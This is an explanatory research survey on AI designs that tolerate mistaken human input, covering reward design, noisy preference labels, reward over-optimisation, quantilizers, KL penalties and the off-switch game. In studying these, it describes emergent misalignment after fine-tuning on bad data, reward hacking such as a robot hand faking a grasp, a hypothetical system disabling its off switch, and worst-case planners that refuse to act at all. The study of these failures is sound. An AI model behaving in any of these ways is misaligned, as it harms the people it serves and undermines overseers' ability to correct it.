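A worst case has to be measured against a reference point, because the zero on a reward scale is usually arbitrary. If the designers describe one of two actions with all zeros, a risk-averse robot will pick that action unless the other one beats it under every sampled function. Of the several reference points the researchers tried, the robot's average behaviour on the training map worked best. With this reference point, the robot in effect prefers routes that resemble what Alice approved.

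They tested the method on simulated maps and counted how often the robot touched lava. In the harder tests, the robot had no lava detector, only 50 noisy readings per square. The designer had fitted a reward to 1,000 examples of the familiar terrains. The robot still avoided lava more often than one that took the reward literally. Both robots did worse when the designer first sorted every square into grass, dirt or target, since a single lava square misread as a target could attract the robot.

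The method makes the robot forgiving of omissions only when the designer forgot something that was absent from her tests. If the training map had flower beds and Alice forgot to penalise driving over them, the robot would take her reward function as evidence that she doesn't mind. Caution also has a drawback, because a robot that avoids everything new will avoid a pot of gold as well as lava. The model assumes that a designer's errors are independent, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left systematic errors and tests with real designers to future work.

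*Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) extends this approach by having designers write a separate reward function for each of several environments. It combines the functions by treating each as an observation of the same true reward. A terrain then goes unnoticed only if it is missing from every environment.

### Mistakes about the machine

Some instructions go wrong because the person is mistaken about what the system can or will do. In an example from *Goal Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2023), a user asks a household robot for a cup of tea. The quickest plan uses poor leaves left at the bottom of the cupboard. The user wanted good tea but didn't mention quality, perhaps because it never occurred to her that the robot would use those leaves.

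She also explains that the robot should do this by fetching a ladder, climbing up, taking the good leaves and making the tea. The robot can't follow this plan because it can't climb ladders, but it can still use the plan as evidence. It can simulate the plan in the world as she believes it to be, and see how she expects things to end up, with the tea made, the good leaves used, and the ladder climbed and standing by the cupboard.

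Let $G^H$ be the goal she stated, $G^*$ her true goal and $S$ the set of facts she expects at the end. Mechergui and Sreedharan call the stated goal misaligned if the robot has some plan that achieves $G^H$ without achieving $G^*$. They assume that

$$G^H \subseteq G^* \subseteq S$$

The true goal includes what she said, and her own plan would have achieved it if her beliefs were right. If the robot can bring about everything in $S$, it does so without needing to ask anything. Otherwise it has to find out which facts she cares about. It might do this by asking whether she would mind tea without water, but asking "Is that all you want?" won't work, because she would never think to say that tea needs water.

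The robot first asks about the facts it expects to be most useful to know. It bases that estimate partly on the probability that a fact belongs to her goal, which is higher if the fact would make her plan look efficient. For example, fetching a ladder makes it more likely that she wants good leaves, because the ladder would be wasted effort if any leaves would do. The robot stops asking when it has a plan that covers everything she might still want, or when she confirms a wish it can't fulfil. In the tea example, it asked an average of 4.2 questions out of a possible 8.

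Mechergui and Sreedharan also ran the method on 25 standard planning problems, after removing one condition from each goal and introducing random errors into the simulated user's beliefs. The robot didn't need to ask any questions in 13 of them. It asked about 29 of the 55 facts in the hardest rover problem, and about nearly every fact in most block-stacking problems.

If its assumptions hold, this design is completely forgiving, because it always finds a plan that achieves the true goal if one exists. But the robot must know exactly what the user believes about it, and she must answer every question correctly. If the robot is wrong about where she thinks the good leaves are, its list of expected facts may omit them, and it will never ask about them.

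Most people make requests without giving a plan, and Tiffany Horter, in *DPhil the Future*, describes an Oxford project for such cases. If someone asks a robot for a tomato when the house has none, or tells it to put fragile dishes in the dishwasher, a language model suggests what they probably meant and the robot checks with them. Horter reports no results yet, but the approach could catch mistakes that conflict with common sense. It would probably miss a mistake like asking for the blue mug when you meant the green one.

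### Ratings and near-certain preferences

Developers of chatbots rely heavily on ratings. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to give the preferred answers higher scores, and the chatbot then learns to produce answers that score well. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the chatbot on the comparisons without a separate reward model. Both usually rely on the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each answer a score $s$ and assumes that

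$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_A-s_B)}}$$

where $A \succ B$ means that a person prefers A to B. This is the Boltzmann model for two options with $\beta = 1$. It lets a system predict comparisons that nobody has made, because the odds combine by simple division:

$$\text{odds}(A \succ C) = \frac{\text{odds}(A \succ B)}{\text{odds}(C \succ B)}$$

If people prefer A to B with probability 0.99, the odds are 99 to 1. If they also prefer C to B with probability 0.99, the odds of A against C are 99/99, and the model predicts that people prefer A to C with probability 0.50. If the first probability is 0.999 instead, the odds of A against B are 999 to 1, the odds of A against C are 999/99, or about 10 to 1, and the predicted probability is about 0.91.

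In 1,000 comparisons of A with B, the difference between 0.99 and 0.999 is nine clicks. Perhaps every rater prefers both A and C to B, and the few votes for B are slips. If the raters who compared A with B made one slip per thousand, while those who compared C with B were tired and made ten, the system will conclude that A is much better than C, even though the difference in votes came only from the raters' carelessness.

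Moderate preferences don't have this problem. If both figures start at 0.70 and one rises to 0.709, the prediction for A against C moves only from 0.50 to about 0.51.

*Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (Xu and Kankanhalli, 2024) proves that this sensitivity has no upper limit as preferences approach certainty, both in the Bradley–Terry model and in any similar model based on score differences. The paper's formula implies that the prediction changes more than ten times as fast as the input for only about 0.3% of all possible pairs of probabilities. But those pairs occur where people almost all agree, as they may well do about dangerous answers.

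To test whether language models behave this way, Xu and Kankanhalli trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with DPO on made-up preferences about dogs, cats and birds. They fixed the first animal's probability of beating the second at 0.99, varied the second's probability of beating the third from 0 to 1, and left out all comparisons between the first and the third. The model's preference on the missing pair swung from near 0 to near 1 after comparatively small changes in the data. Not every swing occurred where the theory predicted. They tentatively attribute this to the model's existing biases and to difficulties in training.

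They suggest having raters rank three or more answers at a time, which reduces the sensitivity but costs more. Comparing A with C directly would also help. Even a hundred such comparisons would largely solve the problem, because near-unanimous votes carry little information about the size of a gap. The sensitivity is therefore a danger mainly for comparisons missing from the data.

### Accurate on average, wrong where it counts

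A reward model can also be accurate on nearly all of its data and still make a chatbot behave badly, because one overrated answer is enough to mislead a system that maximises reward. If a question has 10,000 equally common answers and the reward model overrates only a dangerous one, by 1 point, its average error is 0.0001 points.

A small enough average error does rule this out. If the average error is $\varepsilon$ and every answer makes up at least a share $p$ of the data, no single score can be wrong by more than $\varepsilon/p$. A maximiser's loss is at most twice its largest error, so here

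$$L \le \frac{2\varepsilon}{p}$$

With 10,000 equally common answers, an average error of one in a million limits the loss to 0.02. A real chatbot can produce far more answers than anyone could rate, so $p$ is practically zero for most of them and the bound is useless.

Learning from ratings is also prone to error because people rate the answers the chatbot gives at the start, and training then moves it towards answers that were rare or absent at that time. RLHF normally includes a penalty for moving too far, which limits the shift but doesn't correct the scores the new answers receive.

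### Flipping the labels

The most direct experiments on rating mistakes add wrong labels deliberately. In *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) randomly flipped 0%, 20% or 40% of the preference labels in a dataset of dialogues and one of Reddit summaries. They trained Llama-3.2-3B on each version of the data, both with ordinary DPO and with a variant that corrects for noise. GPT-5 then judged whether the trained model's answers were better than those of the same model before preference training, so a 50% win rate means no improvement.

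| Win rate (%) | 0% flipped | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogues, ordinary DPO | 85.4 | 80.4 | 69.8 |
| Dialogues, corrected DPO | 90.8 | 90.4 | 85.6 |
| Summaries, ordinary DPO | 72.2 | 64.6 | 56.1 |
| Summaries, corrected DPO | 86.3 | 85.3 | 77.2 |

With errors added to 20% of the labels, ordinary training lost between 5 and 8 points, a real but gradual decline. At 40%, it lost most of its benefit on summaries, and the corrected method recovered much of that benefit. Correction helped even with no added errors, presumably because the original labels already contained some. Wang, Liu and colleagues cite estimates that 20% to 40% of the labels in real datasets are wrong.

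In one experiment, a small Qwen model wrote 20 answers to each dialogue prompt, and a reward model chose the one it scored highest. With 40% of labels flipped, the chosen answer beat Qwen's default answer only 43.9% of the time, so people would have been better off without the reward model. The corrected method raised this to 58.2%.

Ordinary training tolerates random flips because they rarely change which answer wins. If everyone prefers one answer and 20% of the labels are flipped, it still wins 80% of its comparisons. The system ends up with the right order and too small a gap. The corrected method changes the training loss. With $\Delta$ as the gap between the scores of the preferred and rejected answers, it is

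$$\mathcal{L}(\Delta) = -\ln\frac{e^{\Delta}+a}{e^{\Delta}+1}, \qquad a = \frac{\eta}{1-\eta}$$

where $\eta$ is the assumed share of wrong labels. With $a = 0$ this is the ordinary loss, which pushes hardest on the pairs where the system most strongly disagrees with the label. Those are often the pairs with wrong labels. With a positive $a$, the push fades to nothing when the disagreement is strong enough, so the system can ignore a label that conflicts with everything else it has learned. Designers don't need to know the true error rate, as long as they don't set $\eta$ below it.

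The theory assumes that one answer in each pair is truly better and that everyone who chose the other made a mistake. If 60% of people honestly prefer a blunt answer and 40% a gentle one, a designer who sets $\eta$ at 40% will get a system that treats the preference for the gentle answer as noise. The correction that makes the method tolerate mistaken ratings also makes it ignore real disagreement.

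Other researchers found a smaller decline. In *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025), ordinary DPO on the same family of dialogues fell from 84.5% to 79.6% as the share of flipped labels rose from zero to 40%. The best of the new losses fell from 85.8% to 82.1%. An older correction called rDPO did no better than ordinary DPO in these tests, although it did far better in those by Wang, Liu and colleagues. Random flips did gradual damage in both sets of experiments, but the amount of damage and the remedies that worked were different.

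All of these experiments flip labels at random, but real raters' mistakes have causes. Wang, Liu and colleagues mention carelessness, lack of knowledge and social bias. Their theory also covers error rates that differ between comparisons, but only if most labels are right in each one. Suppose that 20% of all labels are wrong. If the errors are spread evenly, the better answer wins every comparison by four to one. But if all raters are wrong about the same fifth of the comparisons, perhaps because they all believe a confident false answer, the system learns the reverse of the truth in those comparisons, and neither more ratings nor a corrected loss will help.

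### A few bad lessons

Language models can also learn more from bad examples than anyone intended. In 2025 Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on code with hidden security flaws, and the model began giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment and have reproduced it many times. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) lists 41 datasets that reportedly cause it.

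The share of bad training examples needed to produce visible misalignment depends on which questions the model is tested on. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), researchers trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on 6,000 recipes, of which 10%, 20% or 30% were poisonous fish dishes and the rest harmless dishes without fish. The models never gave a misaligned answer to the standard test questions, so a developer who ran only that test would have concluded that the bad recipes did no harm. But when the questions mentioned fish or the sea, the models did give misaligned answers, and they did so more often when more of the recipes were poisonous.

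Earlier estimates of how much bad training data a model can tolerate may be too optimistic. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained GPT-4o on datasets of 6,000 examples, some correct and some incorrect, and tested it on 44 general questions. Mild misalignment appeared when 25% of the health advice was wrong, but only when 75% of the code was insecure. The researchers also monitored a pattern of activity inside the model that they associate with a "toxic persona". This activity rose substantially with just 5% bad data, when the model still scored zero for misalignment on the test questions. Subtle errors, which a human reviewer would be more likely to miss, did slightly more damage than obvious ones.

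Bad examples also differ in how much harm they do. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, trained the model OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 pieces of bad career advice. Afterwards, about 45% of its answers to general questions were misaligned. Removing a random fifth of the examples made no difference. Removing the fifth that their method rated most influential lowered the rate to about 40%, and removing the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55%.

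Paulo and colleagues also found that a random 5% of the bad advice, about 300 examples, did as much damage on its own as the whole set. In the OpenAI mixtures, 300 bad examples among 5,700 good ones caused no damage that showed up on the test. The models and tests differ, so the results aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that good examples offer some protection and that the number of mistakes is a poor measure of how much damage they do.

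Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues offer one of two competing explanations for the spread. They argue that a model picks up many characters from the text it first learns from, and that strengthening a nasty one is an easy way to fit training examples of bad advice. That character then affects everything else the model does. In their experiments, artificially strengthening the toxic-persona pattern made the original model misbehave, and suppressing it made the misaligned models behave better.

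Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) dispute this in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. They find that a trained model misbehaves more on questions that are closer to its training data, with closeness measured inside the model before training. The rank correlation between distance and misbehaviour averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset. They also find no single direction of misalignment that carries over from one model to another. If they are right, developers could predict where misbehaviour will appear, and the fish recipes are consistent with their account.

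It's unclear how much of this applies to honest mistakes, because the bad advice was machine-written and deliberately wrong, whereas people who write training examples make occasional mistakes of different kinds. When the OpenAI researchers trained models on ordinary human-written data, they saw broad misalignment only if the resulting model was slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. The apparent purpose of an example also matters. According to Paulo and colleagues, training on insecure code did not cause broad misalignment when the request said the code was for teaching. Faulty rewards can also cause misalignment. OpenAI's o3-mini became misaligned when a grader rewarded incorrect answers, even though nobody had shown it examples of them.

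The damage is unusually easy to repair. After 35 short training steps on correct code, the insecure-code model's misalignment score fell to 0.1%, and the same number on correct health advice brought it to 0.5%. Some other bad behaviours did not fully return to normal, and the model retrained on health advice still wrote more insecure code than the one retrained on code. This design is quite forgiving if someone notices the problem but fairly brittle when nobody is checking, and the recipes show how easily everyone could miss it.

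### Learning from a weaker teacher

People may one day have to supervise AI systems that know more than they do, and many of their ratings may then be wrong. In 2023, Burns and colleagues studied this problem using a small language model in place of the human. According to *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), a GPT-4-level model trained only on the labels of a GPT-2-level model closed a substantial part of the performance gap between them. The stronger model made fewer mistakes than the weaker one, even though the labels it was trained on contained the weaker model's mistakes. Researchers call this weak-to-strong generalisation.

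*From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) helps to explain when a student model can correct a weaker teacher's errors, by analysing a simple neural network that learns from a weaker one. With plenty of data, the student corrects the errors early in training, because the true pattern is easier to learn than the exceptions. Its performance can get worse again if training goes on too long.

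*Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) shows that a teacher's accuracy alone doesn't determine how much a student gains, because the student copies some kinds of error and filters out others. Suppose five essays are one, two, three, four and five pages long, and each deserves 10 points. One teacher gives them 12, 9, 8, 9 and 12. A student that can only fit a straight line to marks against length will fit a flat line at 10, which is correct. Another teacher likes long essays and gives 7.6, 8.8, 10, 11.2 and 12.4. Her total squared error is almost the same, 14.4 against 14, but her marks lie on a sloping line, so the student reproduces all her errors. In the paper's setting, choosing how much to trust each teacher by accuracy alone can be worse than the best choice by an arbitrarily large factor.

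Human teachers can make consistent mistakes, such as favoring long essays. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) points out that most research on weak-to-strong generalization assumes clean data, although real teachers often have systematic biases tied to things like demographic groups. It proposes training the student again on the examples where it is most confident. That seems likely to help if the bias leaves the student hesitant, but less likely to help if the student has confidently adopted the bias.

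These findings differ mostly because some errors were random and others systematic. Random label flips lowered performance by a few points, while an error that most raters share reverses what the system learns. But the nine stray clicks in a thousand were also random, and they badly distorted a prediction because there was no direct comparison to correct it. Alice's omission was not random, yet the robot coped with it because it knew which map she had used. In both cases, the outcome depended on whether the system had other information to correct the mistake. When raters share a bias, their other ratings have it too, so experiments that flip labels at random probably make learning from ratings look more forgiving than it is.

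## Designs that limit how hard they optimise

Mistaken ratings do more damage the harder a system searches for a high score. Imagine a clinic where a language model drafts replies to patients' letters and a reward model scores the drafts from 0 to 10. The staff who rated the training examples scored long, confident answers too highly. One draft in a thousand is long, confident and medically wrong, and the reward model scores these drafts 10, although sending one is really worth −40. Its other scores are correct and spread evenly over the scale.

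On average, the scores are off by only 0.05 points. The clinic could send the first draft, or have the model write several and send the highest-scoring one, which researchers call best-of-n sampling.

| Drafts per letter | Average score of the reply | Harmful replies | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 0.1% | 4.95 |
| 10 | 9.1 | 1% | 8.6 |
| 100 | 9.9 | 9.5% | 5.1 |
| 1,000 | 9.99 | 63% | −21.6 |

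Every row uses the same reward model. Good replies can't score above 10, so writing more drafts soon stops improving them, but it keeps raising the chance that a bad reply gets the highest score. Because the scores keep rising, someone who looked only at them would think the replies were steadily improving.

### How true reward rises and falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this effect in language models. Human ratings were too expensive for so many measurements, so they used a large "gold" reward model to label 100,000 pairs of answers instead. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models on up to 90,000 of these pairs, optimised a chatbot against each proxy by best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning, and scored the results with the gold model. The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell.

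To measure how far the chatbot had moved, they used $d$, the square root of the KL divergence between its new and original behaviour. The gain in gold score followed one formula for best-of-n and another for reinforcement learning:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the initial gain and $\beta$ sets how quickly over-optimisation reduces it. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from experiments with up to 1,000 answers per question, and it still worked with up to 60,000.

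Larger proxies and more training data both led to better gold scores, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. In a comparison of two chatbot sizes, the larger one gained less from the training, but both began to over-optimise at almost the same distance, when their gold scores peaked.

Ordinary random error can't explain the fall. Suppose the proxy score $\hat x$ is the true reward $X$ plus independent noise $Z$, and that both are normally distributed with mean zero. Then

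$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid \hat x] = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}\;\hat x$$

If the two variances are equal, half of any gain in the proxy score is real, so true reward keeps rising with it. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in true reward mainly to the chatbot's drift towards answers unlike those in the training data, where a feature such as length may no longer be a sign of quality.

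These experiments leave out human mistakes, because the gold model's labels are correct by definition. Gao and colleagues call this their main limitation, and mention a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball. If real raters replaced the gold model, the gold curve would reflect their mistakes, so true reward could peak before the ratings did.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), Rafael Rafailov and colleagues found a similar pattern in DPO and related methods, which have no separate reward model. Correcting for answer length did not fix the problem and may have made it worse.

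Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how far a system should optimise if it has $M$ comparisons to learn from. In their model, the true rewards of possible answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. The average gain over the original behaviour is then at most

$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

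where $K$ is the KL divergence the system may use and $p$ is the share of answers relevant to a given question. The second limit arises because $M$ comparisons cover at most $2M$ answers, of which about $2pM$ are relevant, and the best of $N$ normal draws is only about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log N}$ above average. A larger $K$ than the data can support therefore adds nothing to the possible gain, and it gives the system more room to exploit the proxy's errors.

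In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, the peak true reward grew roughly in line with $\sqrt{\log M}$ as the number of comparisons, $M$, rose from 600 to 300,000. If the two were exactly proportional, 500 times as many comparisons would have raised the peak by only about 40%. The trend held, with a slightly looser fit, when random errors reversed 33.6% of the labels. These errors followed the Bradley–Terry model, so they were most common between answers of similar quality, and the result is little evidence of what happens when raters share a bias. The researchers also used the gold scores to find each peak, and developers don't have such scores for real users.

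### The quantilizer

Jessica Taylor of MIRI proposed the quantilizer, which picks at random from the best-scoring fraction $q$ of the options that a trusted source would produce. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a summary of her work, suggests weighting each action by how likely a human is to take it, which makes the quantilizer a compromise between a human and a maximiser. At the clinic, the language model's ordinary drafting could serve as the trusted source if the model had learned to write by imitating the nurses.

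Let $\gamma(a)$ be the probability of action $a$ under the base distribution. The quantilizer sorts the actions by score and keeps the best ones until their probabilities add up to $q$. It drops the rest and divides the remaining probabilities by $q$, so that they add up to 1. (An action on the boundary keeps only part of its probability.) No action can therefore become more than $1/q$ times as likely as before:

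$$Q(a) \le \frac{\gamma(a)}{q}$$

Now let $c(a)$ be any harm that the objective overlooks, with $c(a)$ never below zero. Multiplying both sides by $c(a)$ and adding up over all actions gives

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[c] = \sum_a Q(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_a \gamma(a)\,c(a) = \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_\gamma[c]$$

The scores don't appear in this proof, so the bound holds however wrong they are. At the clinic, the harm that the scores miss averages 0.05 points per ordinary draft. With $q = 0.1$, it can't average more than 0.5 points per reply. Replies then score 9.5 on average, so their true value averages at least 9.0, whichever drafts are overrated. With $q = 0.01$ the guaranteed average drops to 4.95, no better than sending a random draft, and with $q = 0.001$ it is about −40.

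Best-of-n sampling satisfies a similar bound. A draft can be chosen only if it is among the $n$ that the model writes, and the probability of that is at most $n$ times the draft's base probability. With ten drafts, the bound on hidden harm is therefore the same as for a quantilizer with $q = 0.1$, but with 60,000 drafts the harm can grow by a factor of 60,000.

Taylor also proved that no other design can score higher and keep the same guarantee. If a design made one action more than $1/q$ times as likely as the base distribution does, that action might carry all the hidden harm and break the bound. Within this limit, a design scores highest by giving the top-scoring actions as much probability as the limit allows, which is what a quantilizer does.

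An older idea, called satisficing, is to accept any plan that is good enough. Taylor and colleagues describe a system that needs a plan with a 99.9% chance of making at least 1,234,567 paper clips. The first plan it considers might be to make as many as physically possible, which would pass. A quantilizer would rarely choose that plan if people rarely do such things.

Quantilizers can tolerate omissions, misjudged weights and wildly wrong scores, as long as the resulting harm is rare under the base distribution. For example, MIRI imagines a system that has to reduce cancer and could do so by making another fatal illness more common. People who work on cancer hardly ever propose this, so a quantilizer whose base distribution imitates them is unlikely to do it, even if its makers forgot to rule it out.

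The design doesn't forgive mistakes that the trusted people often make themselves. If 2% of the nurses' own replies were harmful and got top scores, a quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ would send only harmful replies. Ryan Carey argues in *When to use quantilization* (2019) that any failures teachers forget when they write a reward function ought not to be ones they frequently commit. This seems reasonable for bizarre plans but less so for habits and biases, which can affect both what people do and what they reward.

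The bound also assumes that the objective leaves out only harms, not benefits. Suppose it leaves out 100 points of good from half of all ordinary actions and 100 points of harm from the other half. Copying the base distribution is harmless on average, but the top-scoring tenth of actions might all come from the harmful half. Carey concludes that if hidden effects can be arbitrarily good or bad, only exact imitation keeps a guarantee. If hidden harm has a known, small limit, a maximiser may be better.

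Quantilizers also handle repeated decisions poorly. Suppose a nurse raises a patient's dose on one day in ten, independently of earlier days. Ten increases in a row would be dangerous, but they would happen only once in ten billion ten-day periods. If increases make up the best-scoring tenth of each day's options, a quantilizer with $q = 0.1$ raises the dose every day. The daily bound still holds, but the dangerous ten-day sequence is ten billion times as likely.

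A quantilizer that chose among complete ten-day plans would make that sequence at most ten times as likely, though its average daily decision would be only slightly better than the nurse's. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilizers to sequences of decisions and gives an efficient algorithm, but it assumes that the harms at different steps are independent, whereas the harm in the dosing example comes from the combination of doses.

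LessWrong's *Quantilization* describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. Carey wrote in 2019 that finding out whether it is useful for realistic tasks would mainly require experiments.

### Penalising distance from a trusted policy

Chatbot developers already limit optimisation in a different way. A policy is a rule that gives each possible action a probability. In RLHF, the system usually looks for a policy $\pi$ that scores well but stays close to the original policy $\pi_0$:

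$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_\pi[\hat r] - \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0), \qquad \text{which gives}\quad \pi(a) \propto \pi_0(a)\,e^{\hat r(a)/\lambda}$$

Here $\hat r$ is the proxy reward, and a larger $\lambda$ means more caution. At the clinic, with $\lambda = 1$, the average score is about 9.0 and harmful drafts make up 1% of replies, so the penalty works well. But if the scale had no upper limit and the reward model gave each harmful draft 20 points, harmful drafts would make up more than 99% of replies. A quantilizer would behave as before, because it uses only the order of the scores.

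The penalty is therefore forgiving of errors that are small compared with $\lambda$, including most of those caused by raters' random slips, but it is much less reliable against large overestimates. Cross and colleagues report that Kwa and colleagues (2024) found conditions under which RLHF is likely to suffer from a catastrophic form of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure becomes unreliable once people aim for it.

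Whether the penalty can fail in this way depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. Suppose a system moves 1% of its probability to answers that the proxy overrates by 1,000 points, which raises its average score by 10. If those answers originally had probability $p$, this adds roughly $0.01 \times \ln(0.01/p)$ to the KL divergence.

If the errors have a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, an error of 1,000 is so improbable that the divergence rises by about 5,000. The system won't make those answers more likely unless $\lambda$ is tiny. If instead the share of answers with errors above $x$ is $1/x^2$, an example of a heavy tail, then $p$ is one in a million for an error of 1,000, and the divergence rises by less than 0.1. For errors of a million points, the average score would rise by 10,000 and the divergence by less than 0.25.

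If the errors in the score have heavy tails, the gain in score will outgrow the penalty once the system searches far enough, whatever the value of $\lambda$. The answers it finds will be no better on average than the original policy's if the errors are unrelated to quality, and worse if the most overrated answers tend to be harmful. Real systems can produce only finitely many answers, so their scores can't grow without limit, but a few extreme overestimates may be enough to cause the same problem.

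Gao and colleagues found that the penalty let the chatbot reach a higher proxy score at a given distance from the original policy, but not a higher gold score. The penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early, although they warn that this may depend on their settings. They point out that a small, well-aimed change can greatly alter behaviour. They also found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling to achieve the same improvement, so a distance that is safe for one method may be unsafe for another.

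Carey considers systems that add a penalty for unusual actions to the score and then pick the single best action. These don't solve the problem either, because they put all their probability on one action, which may be the one with the hidden harm, and so have no worst-case bound.

A related design penalises changes in the world instead of changes in behaviour. Taylor and colleagues describe a system that builds a house for someone while trying to have as little impact as possible. The system might build the house and then keep the owner out, because living there would affect the owner's life and the local economy.

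New feedback can extend the range in which a proxy is reliable. If developers train a new reward model after each of $k$ stages, Gao and colleagues' formula predicts an extra gain of $\beta d \log k$, assuming that each new proxy is as good as the last. The new feedback would help with answers the first raters never saw, but it wouldn't correct biases that the new raters shared with them.

### Planning for the worst plausible objective

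A system can also keep a set $\mathcal{U}$ of plausible objectives and choose the policy with the best worst case, as in the risk-averse planning used with inverse reward design. With a fallback policy $\pi_0$ as the reference point, it solves

$$\max_\pi\ \min_{u \in \mathcal{U}}\ \big(\mathbb{E}_\pi[u] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[u]\big)$$

The fallback always scores zero, so the chosen policy's worst case can't be below zero. If the true objective is in the set, people end up at least as well off as under the fallback. This makes the design forgiving of any mistake its makers allowed for, whether an omission, a wrong weight or a biased rating. It doesn't offer this protection if the true objective is outside the set.

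The difficulty is deciding how wide to make the set. Suppose the clinic's system can send a short reply, send a long one, or leave the letter for a nurse.

| Choice | If patients want brevity | If patients want detail | If any advice by letter is harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short reply | 6 | 2 | −5 |
| Long reply | −1 | 8 | −5 |
| No reply | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the system considers only the first two objectives and has to pick one option, it sends the short reply, whose worst case is 2. Once its makers add the third objective, it sends nothing, even if they think that objective has only a 1% chance of being right, because the worst case doesn't depend on probabilities. Adding an objective can lower a reply's worst case but can't raise it, while doing nothing stays at zero. With a wide enough set of objectives, the system never replies. If patients wanted brevity, it then loses 6 points on every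 letter.

*Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes the same tension between safety and usefulness in uncertain predictions in fields such as medicine and finance. Conformal prediction aims to produce sets of answers that include the right one at a chosen rate, such as 95% of the time. A designer could similarly aim for a set of objectives that includes the right one, but Taylor and colleagues consider 95% too low where a single error could do great damage.

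Some developers approximate worst-case planning by training several reward models and using the lowest score, or by lowering scores based on little data. Aouad and colleagues cite work showing that such methods can reduce over-optimisation. The title of one cited paper, by Eisenstein and colleagues (2023), says that ensembles of reward models don't eliminate it. The models' scores are likely to differ on unfamiliar answers, so using the lowest is helpful there, but all the models will inherit any bias that the raters share.

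The quantilizer also plans for the worst case, but the set of possibilities it considers leaves out the most paralysing ones. It guards against every hidden harm whose average under the base distribution is small. Ordinary behaviour can't do much harm on average under any of these possibilities, so imitating it remains acceptable, and the system can improve on imitation.

### What caution costs when the input was right

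If all the clinic's scores had been correct, a maximiser with enough drafts to choose from would have scored almost 10 points per reply. The quantilizer with $q = 0.1$ would have scored 9.5, and the penalised policy with $\lambda = 1$ about 9.0. The two limited designs lose few points because good drafts are common among those the nurses would write anyway, and the system only has to select them.

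Caution reduces an AI's usefulness much more when the best option is something people almost never do. If one research plan in a million would lead to a cure, a quantilizer with $q = 0.1$ picks such a plan at most once in 100,000 attempts. To make success likely, $q$ would have to be close to one in a million, and hidden harm could then grow by a factor of nearly a million. Taylor and colleagues see this as the main problem with quantilizers, because it is hard to find a base distribution that is safe to sample from and whose top 1% will usually solve the task. A penalty on distance has a similar drawback because it discourages a system from making very rare actions common.

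For tasks that people can already do fairly well, too much caution often does less harm than too little. Under Gao and colleagues' formula for best-of-n sampling, a developer who stops at half the best distance $d$ still gets 75% of the possible gain, while one who goes twice the best distance gets none. The losses are smaller with reinforcement learning, where the developer gets about 85% of the gain at half the best distance and about 61% at twice the best distance.

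## Designs that ask and defer

The clinic's system could also show each draft to a nurse before sending it. The nurse could stop a harmful reply that the scores had missed, so the system wouldn't need to identify which scores were wrong. How much protection such a deferring design offers depends on how often people answer correctly and whether the system still asks when its confidence is very high.

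### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a very simple version of this situation. A robot is considering an action but doesn't know the action's value, $U$, to a person. It can act at once, which may mean disabling its off switch. It can switch itself off, which is worth zero. Or it can propose the action and wait for the person to either let it go ahead or switch it off. The robot aims to satisfy the person's true preferences as well as possible.

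By the robot's own estimate, acting at once is worth $\mathbb{E}[U]$ on average. A person who judges correctly allows the action if $U$ is positive and stops it if $U$ is negative, so waiting is worth $\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)]$. In every possible case, $\max(U,0)$ is at least as large as $U$ and at least as large as 0. The same must hold for the averages:

$$\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)] \;\ge\; \max\big(\mathbb{E}[U],\,0\big)$$

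Deferring is therefore never worse than acting or switching off, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks $U$ could be either positive or negative. The person prevents harm that the robot would have caused by acting, and allows benefits that it would have lost by switching itself off.

The result holds only if the person's choice is related to the value of the action. If lightning switched the robot off half the time, waiting would be worth only half of $\mathbb{E}[U]$, and a robot that expected good results would do better to act at once. The robot also has to be uncertain about $U$. Otherwise the person can't tell it anything new, and she can only make things worse by choosing wrongly. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot that is sure of $U$ will wait only for someone who never errs. This applies to a system that treats a fixed reward function as complete and correct.

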